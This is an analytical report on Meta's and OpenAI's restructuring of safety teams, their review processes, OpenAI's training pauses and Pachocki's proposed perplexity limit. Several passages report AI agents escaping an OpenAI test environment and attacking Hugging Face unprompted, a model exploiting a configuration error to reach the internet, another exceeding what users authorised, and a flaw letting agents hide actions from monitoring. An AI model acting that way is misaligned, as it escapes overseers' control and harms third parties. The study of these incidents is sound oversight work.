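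The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team, which had about 20 members. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company but didn't guarantee them jobs, according to CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. The team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier that year.

Meta's stated reason was that separate teams for specific issues would do better than one general team. Specialists know more about their own fields, but a general team can notice harms that fall outside all of them. The race filter was arguably one such harm, since it had little to do with privacy, misinformation or child safety.

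Meta also had less money than it was used to. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had said that teams would shrink. But even at $500,000 a person, the team would have cost $10 million a year, a thousandth of the $10 billion Meta was investing in the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. The need to save money explains why Meta was looking for cuts, but not why it chose this team, which it did before the chatbot race began.

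### Responsible AI staff join the generative AI unit

Meta also had a Responsible AI team, which looked for harms in its AI systems. In the summer of 2022, the company made it part of a group called Social Impact, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Meta laid off some of the team's members in 2023. *Meta shuts down its responsible AI team following internal restructuring*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, reports that the team was cut by half. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quotes Business Insider's description of what remained as a "shell of a team" with "little autonomy".

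In October 2023, Meta (2023) described its safety practices to the British government for the AI Safety Summit, writing that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". About four weeks later, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team.

Most of the Responsible AI team's staff went to the generative AI unit and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta told Reuters that it wanted to bring them closer to the development of its core products. Spokesman Jon Carvill said they would still support responsible AI work across the company, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

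Competition is a more plausible cause here than in 2022. Meta was investing heavily in AI models to compete with OpenAI and Google, and it reorganised its AI teams that year to work faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). The split moved responsible AI staff into the unit that was trying to catch up. But unlike in Microsoft's case, there is no known recording of an executive linking the split to release dates. The split also took away little authority if Business Insider was right that the team had little left.

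### From reviewers to software

Meta checks new products for privacy, safety and security risks before launch. Part of this process is legally required, unlike either ethics team. Meta reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 over its handling of personal data, and that agreement requires it to carry out privacy reviews, according to employees cited in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). In 2019 Meta paid $5 billion for breaking the agreement and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

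Under the old process, people did nearly all the reviewing. A product team filled in forms about its plan. A programme manager then brought the team together with legal, policy, security and marketing staff to agree on safeguards, according to Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*. The team couldn't release the product to Meta's billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

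The reviewers sometimes used this power. During the pandemic, the company postponed a grant programme for small European businesses until it confirmed that its safeguards for their data were adequate, according to Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020).

In early 2025 Meta decided to give its privacy teams less authority to delay launches. It also planned to re-examine their earlier decisions, because some practices had become "risk-averse". The Information reported this from a company memo, according to TheFly's *Meta curbing privacy teams' clout over product releases*.

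On 31 May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. In the new process, a product team answers a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements the product must meet. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements. Staff still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. Internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews even of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions on products and data in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

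Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or roughly 90 every working day, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If software handled 90% of them, people would review about nine a day.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's description. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed that product teams would get instant decisions, but said that people write the rules in advance and software applies them. For example, a new product might go through a set of data deletion rules before a final human review.

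There is a good case for automating such checks. Katriel Cohn-Gordon, a Meta engineer, compares the old way to asking programmers for screenshots to prove that their code passes its tests, when a computer could run the tests. A program that checks whether a product deletes data is more reliable than a form on which someone has ticked "yes". Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov (2026) write in the summary of their talk, *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, that Meta has about 500 requirements and relies on automatic checks for roughly half of them.

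Katie Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, told NPR that Meta would need more AI to move quickly and keep its quality high, but that people should still check the software.

### A dating filter under both processes

Suppose Meta's dating team proposed the race filter again. Under the old process, the team would fill in a form saying it planned to use people's stated race to decide which profiles to show. A lawyer might ask whether the law treats race as sensitive data, and a security specialist might ask who could see it. Someone from policy might then ask what happens to people whom many users filter out. That question goes beyond data handling and could lead Meta to drop the feature.

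Under the new process, the team would enter the same facts in the questionnaire. The software would flag race as sensitive and list requirements, perhaps that users must consent and that Meta must delete the information on request. The team could meet all these data-handling requirements and launch a filter that still let users exclude people by race.

Software could also be more consistent than human reviewers. If Meta had turned its earlier decision into a written rule against race filters, the program would apply that rule every time, while a new reviewer might not know about it.

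But suppose the team instead proposed a filter by postcode. It could truthfully answer that the feature doesn't use race, so the rule wouldn't apply. A reviewer who knew that many American cities are racially divided by neighbourhood might see that filtering by postcode could have much the same effect as filtering by race, though a tired reviewer with dozens of other cases might miss it. The old process gave someone outside the product team a chance to notice, but the new one does so only if the case reaches a person.

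### Who decides that a case is new

Meta says people still judge "novel and complex issues" and that it automates only "low-risk decisions". It also audits the automated decisions. It says senior experts make the critical decisions about products that its written requirements don't cover, including some AI products, and then turn those decisions into new requirements.

Whether a new kind of case gets human review depends largely on who recognises that it is new. According to NPR's account of the documents, the product team decides whether to ask for a manual review. Sherman said that people take over when the automated review flags a problem or has no rule for it. Both accounts can be true, but a questionnaire contains only what the product team knows and thinks to mention. A team that hadn't thought about race would consider the postcode filter routine.

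Krieger, the former head of Responsible Innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and aren't rewarded mainly for protecting privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineers. Even so, an engineer close to a deadline has a reason not to look for a problem that would delay the launch.

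In a later official account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI can now scan proposals early in development and look for problems while engineers are writing the code, which makes the process less dependent on a questionnaire. In most cases AI does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Manual processes are to be "the fallback — not the default".

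This is closer to NPR's description than Sherman's denial suggested, although Protti also insists that people make the rules. He doesn't say how often experts overrule the software, which would be the most useful figure for judging it.

Allyn and Bond name growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others as one cause of the change. Sherman said that AI would "help speed up processes". Together with the memo on delays, these statements are the best evidence that competition has weakened safety work at Meta. They fit the expectation that a company in a race first cuts the work that delays releases. However, two of the three named rivals are social media apps, so the competition is wider than a race to build the best AI model.

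Politics may also have contributed. Meta told employees about the new process shortly after it ended fact-checking and loosened its rules on hate speech, when Zuckerberg was trying to win favour with Donald Trump. One former employee called the hurry "almost self-defeating", because outsiders examine every new Meta product and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

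### Fewer people in the risk organisation

Meta argues that automation gives experts more time for difficult cases, but this works only if Meta keeps enough experts. In October 2025 it laid off more than 100 people in its privacy and risk teams. Protti wrote to staff that Meta had replaced custom manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process and so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did".

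The cuts affected product risk programme managers, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. If their work resembled the role described in the job advertisement, Meta was losing some of the people who brought different specialists together to discuss a product. A spokesman, Thomas Richards, said the company wanted to "innovate faster while maintaining high compliance standards", as quoted in Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

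Meta didn't need the savings this time, as its annual revenue had almost doubled since 2020, to $164.5 billion in 2024. Radical Compliance suggests that the company may have matured and no longer needed so many people for manual work, but also that employers in general may use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. Without knowing how large the risk teams were before the cuts, nobody outside Meta can tell how much capacity they lost.

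That same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI unit. The unit's head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang was writing about AI development, but risk review also consists largely of conversations before a decision, and leaders who see such conversations mainly as a source of delay are unlikely to protect it.

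In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his deputies planned to shrink many teams by 60% and give much of their work to AI, according to *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* (Orosz, 2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation. Meta laid off about 10% of employees in May and dropped plans for a second round. Around then, a fault let people take over any Instagram account by asking an AI support bot to change the account's email address. A security check before launch should catch a fault like that, but Orosz links such failures to the loss and reassignment of engineers, not to automated risk review.

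### The chatbot rules

One case at Meta suggests that having an ethics specialist in the room does not always stop harmful decisions, although critics of the cuts tend to assume it would. Jeff Horwitz's Reuters investigation *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August, found that the company's internal rules permitted chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children.

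The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Horwitz reported that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The document included a caveat that the rules didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. They were a minimum standard, yet they permitted the worst behaviour, which a minimum standard is meant to rule out.

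The approvals don't show what each person thought. The chief ethicist may have objected to these passages and been overruled, or may have approved a very long document without reading them closely. Either way, an ethicist had a formal role in the decision, and the rules still permitted romantic roleplay with minors. Meta had also moved most of its Responsible AI staff into the generative AI unit almost two years earlier, so it presumably had specialists close to the people building its chatbots. Keeping the old team separate might have helped, but only if its objections had more influence than advice at Meta usually did.

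The case is also relevant to automated review. If people write the rules and software applies them, as Sherman described, the software will apply a bad rule as consistently as a good one. A human reviewer looking at a particular chatbot for teenagers could have doubted that the rule was meant seriously.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that allowing users to post troubling material differs from producing it. Meta had spent years deciding what other people could say on its platforms, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Tolerance that might be defensible for users' posts is much harder to defend for those replies.

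Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's AI chatbots in September 2023. After the investigation, he complained in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* that the company hadn't revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta revised them a little earlier, when Reuters asked about them, but Markey's point stands because a journalist's questions led to the correction rather than Meta's own process.

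In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block particular AI characters or turn off private chats with all of them, though not its general AI assistant (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*.

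Meta's pause on teen access to its AI characters was a real restriction on a product. Its timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that Meta was due in court in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harms to children. Meta may also have needed the time to build the parental controls it had promised.

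### Virtue AI and the delayed Muse model

In June 2026 Meta was hiring safety specialists again. It recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, along with other employees. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that they were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety measures. Virtue AI had developed software that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government's standards institute.

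Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. An internal memo that Axios obtained described keeping AI systems safe as "foundational" when Meta was releasing them to billions of people.

Gold reported in Semafor on 2 October 2026 that Meta was letting Virtue AI go after about four months (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). Meta spokesman Andy Stone attributed this to clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

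This is Meta's account, and "work styles" is vague. The newcomers may have worked too slowly for Meta, wanted more independence than it would give them, or not got on with their managers. Only the first would clearly support the race explanation. Start-up founders often leave after joining a large company, though seldom this soon, and Meta also let go of employees who had come with these founders.

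In *AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고*, the Korean broadcaster SBS contrasts the dismissals with calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development through an industry body. Zuckerberg opposed the idea, saying that developers should set their own pace. He reportedly told Trump so and helped stop the plan. Song had recently joined senior researchers from AI companies in warning that very rapid AI progress could lead to human extinction. Her views may have been awkward for Meta, but no report says they led to her departure.

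In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

The delay is evidence that Meta does not always put speed first. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have released the model on time, unless it feared that a faulty model would hurt it more than the delay. Zuckerberg also had a reason to tell the story, because it supported his case against outside rules. Meta sets its own pace, so it can speed up again when a rival pulls ahead. The delay would be stronger evidence if Meta published what its testers found and what it fixed before release.

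## OpenAI: safety teams dissolved and training paused, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on the risks and effects of advanced AI, and it split up the work of a fourth. Almost no one lost their job. Team leaders resigned or took other roles, and the company moved most of their staff elsewhere. In August and September 2026, OpenAI also paused some of its training for safety reasons, which shows that speed wasn't its only concern.

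| Team | Task | End | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist |
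| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Leads for each subject report to Saachi Jain |

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Leike. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Developers do this partly by having people rate a model's answers, but that method stops working once the model is so capable that nobody can tell whether its answers are good. The team gave itself four years to solve this problem. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale.

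In its best-known experiment, the team used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 still did much better than the weaker model, performing at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, so a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model, but not the best it can do.

Research like this uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. The promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, though it is often retold as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would shrink from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth.

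Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips and had never given it close to the promised 20%. The company had also never told the team how it would calculate that figure. It could have meant an equal share every year or very little until the fourth year, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to keep its promise. OpenAI made that argument much harder by dissolving the team after ten months.

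### Leike's resignation

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model whose safety tests some employees later described as rushed. On 17 May, Leike explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

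OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike in a long statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* calls vague. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that they would weigh feedback carefully. They accepted that safety requirements might delay releases.

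Neowin writes that both men had complained about safety. Only Leike did so publicly. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but in his farewell he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Fortune's report supports Leike's complaint about computing power, although its sources may have been his colleagues. Schulman gave a different account when he left for Anthropic that August, writing that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to alignment research. They may have increased their support after the dispute in May, or Schulman may have wanted to leave on good terms.

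The public statements departing staff made before that row are a poor guide to what they thought. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked them to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

The race explanation fits Superalignment better than it fits Microsoft's ethics team. A seven-person advisory team costs a large company almost nothing, but the chips Leike wanted could also have run ChatGPT or trained the next model. His team therefore competed directly with OpenAI's products for chips, as in the models where a firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. But Leike blamed products, not rivals, and OpenAI might have been short of chips even without a competitor.

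The team's leaders left before OpenAI closed it, so OpenAI didn't close it to get rid of them. OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and kept the team together.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had written the 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield on cooperation between labs. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

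Newspapers quoted the first remark far more often than the second. Brundage left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry he was writing about. OpenAI moved his economic researchers under its new chief economist and spread the rest of the team across the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left about a month later, partly because the team no longer existed. Press counts of departures can therefore miss people who are reassigned first and leave later.

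Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher who later described the Indian Bing test, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of AGI safety specialists at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate left out people who worked on the safety of current products.

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The team's six or seven members helped employees and the public understand the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its members other work. The company called this a routine reorganisation. The loss to safety was probably small, because the team's work was closer to communication than to testing.

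Achiam became chief futurist, assigned to study how AI would change the world. He had left by August 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on ethics, had also left.

Each of these teams ended when its leader resigned or changed jobs. Saving money is an unlikely reason, since almost everyone else stayed on the payroll. OpenAI seems instead to organise safety work around particular people, without much concern about losing a team when its leader goes. Google, by contrast, expanded its responsible AI research after Gebru and Mitchell left.

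### Safety under the head of research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

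A merger could let safety staff learn about new models earlier, and Glaese could stop a research project herself if it looked dangerous. But she is now responsible for both progress and caution. If she settles a dispute in favour of progress, her superiors may never hear about it. Someone in Heidecke's position who reported separately could have raised it with them.

Wired reported the merger on 10 July. The next day, AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment began attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The merger was too recent to have caused the attack, but it meant that OpenAI had only an interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, when it had to deal with the consequences.

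### What happened to Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023, telling the organisers of the British government's AI Safety Summit that it would monitor catastrophic risks and do the research needed to assess them. The team tested whether a model could help people make weapons, for example, and designed ways to contain the danger.

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

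Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts largely describe the same arrangement, with senior staff in charge of separate subjects. The dispute is over whether these people still form one team. OpenAI says they do, and the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

Whether anyone still looks at all of a model's risks together matters more than a name on an organisation chart. Constantin concludes that no single team now does this. Jain could, because the subject leaders report to her, but she also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

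The attack on Hugging Face illustrates a risk that spans more than one subject. It required hacking skills, which belong to cybersecurity, but the agents used them against a target nobody had told them to attack. A cybersecurity specialist might measure how well a model can break into a system without testing whether it would do so without being told to. Other staff at OpenAI study that kind of misbehaviour, but somebody has to combine the two sets of findings. Meta faced the same difficulty when it replaced its general Responsible Innovation team with specialists.

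The split doesn't change who has the final say, because the Preparedness team supplied evidence and never had a veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* calls the changes "staff cuts", but according to Constantin nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, gave "streamlining" as the reason. Altman had also told employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The cutbacks weren't limited to safety teams, as the company had also dropped its video app, Sora.

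Anthropic had also pulled ahead of OpenAI during this period. By August 2026 OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. That gave OpenAI a good reason to tell its staff to concentrate on the main product. Competition therefore plausibly contributed to the split, but the evidence is much weaker than the Microsoft recording. Nobody has published a remark in which an OpenAI executive said that Preparedness had delayed a release.

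### Two pauses and a cancelled release

On 18 August, the day OpenAI denied having disbanded Preparedness, it also announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. For models it intended to release, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run started, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

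The next pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese summary of the company's account.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so publicly until 23 October. During the pause, it cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

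Two outside non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review earlier in 2026. They reported on 22 October that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

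OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what users authorised it to do. Inc. Russia writes that OpenAI later described this as a delay while its developers brought the model up to the company's safety standards, which means it could still be released once it meets them.

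On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its fullest account of these events. The company wrote that the Hugging Face attack had shown it couldn't rely on isolated test environments alone. It now has a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control room works through the computers that run the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

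Under the new process, developers have to give stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training. The company accepts that this will slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, had already argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing its reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it would be hard to match the rigour of those industries.

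These measures are more demanding than a review just before release, because a model can do damage while still in training. They also go beyond what the ethics workers described in earlier sections could usually get. But OpenAI designed and runs these measures, and it can change them.

### Three researchers fired

On the day it resumed training, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Nobody has reported a connection between the two decisions. Most of the other people who left OpenAI's safety teams chose to leave.

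The investigation began after a September article about the design of Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The design reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

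OpenAI said it had fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They deny being the source of the leak and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said the company told him he had broken its trust by talking to a third party through unapproved channels. The three had been urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible and to work more closely with outsiders.

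OpenAI's stated reason for the firings could be true. A lab has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and even Anthropic, which had just promised METR "employee-like access", told its staff not to share model architectures. But OpenAI hasn't published its evidence for the "pattern of misconduct" it alleged, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The case resembles Mitchell's dismissal from Google, which involved both a security breach and a dispute over ethics that were hard to separate.

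Competition is at least part of the context. OpenAI guards its designs closely because a rival could copy them, but outsiders need to know something about those designs to judge whether people can still monitor the models. As competition makes secrecy more valuable, safety staff take a greater risk when they talk to anyone outside the company.

Wang worried that employees would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". In November OpenAI announced that it would let staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from the inside. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have access like employees'. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations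 seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read the company's internal messages.

Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An employee with a serious complaint would therefore have to make it with the company's knowledge. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

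At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had resumed training its best models four weeks earlier.

### Pachocki's limit

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had been calling for restraint since early September. He wrote then that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 22 November he proposed that all developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better.

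He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.7. If he uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, a model at that level is about as unsure of the next token, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

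Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity, unlike tests of particular skills, could apply even to dangers nobody has thought to test for. He also expects models near this level to be harder to monitor and more aware that they are being tested, which would make other tests less reliable.

Comparing labs is difficult, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, so that the logarithms add up to −90 for both. If the first splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second into 150, their log-perplexities are 90/120 = 0.75 and 90/150 = 0.6. With a limit of 0.69, only the second lab would have to stop, although its model is no better at predicting the text.

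Labs could solve that problem by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, provided they all used the same text and none had trained on it, but other problems would remain. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them because it calculated them with internal code.

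Publishing the scores could even make a race worse, for the reason given in *Racing to the Precipice*, unless labs had already agreed on a limit and used the scores to check on one another. OpenAI began publishing them before any such agreement existed.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki didn't propose a number for the first limit or a date. His example of what labs would have to achieve before going further was a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. That is close to what the three fired researchers had been asking for. OpenAI's research leaders had said they agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

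### Altman's essay

Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, he and Brockman published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people couldn't understand it. They also wanted developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

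The two men argued that common standards would stop careful labs from falling behind. They wrote that OpenAI had made major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same, and that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". They added that OpenAI would forgo superintelligence if the only way to achieve it was to surrender human control, and that other frontier labs should promise the same.

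This is the reasoning of a lab in the middle zone of the worked example, which does best by being careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too. Altman had told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks him for wishing somebody would slow AI down when he runs one of the largest labs. The criticism is a little unfair, because one lab that slows down alone may achieve little. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't oblige it to do anything until others agree, and Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

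OpenAI's own safety framework has a similar condition, which lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A few hours before the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, so at least one rival was already being careful when Altman and Brockman asked for cooperation.

### Influence or incidents

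The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes slow down for safety, though it is less clear that its safety staff can make it do so.

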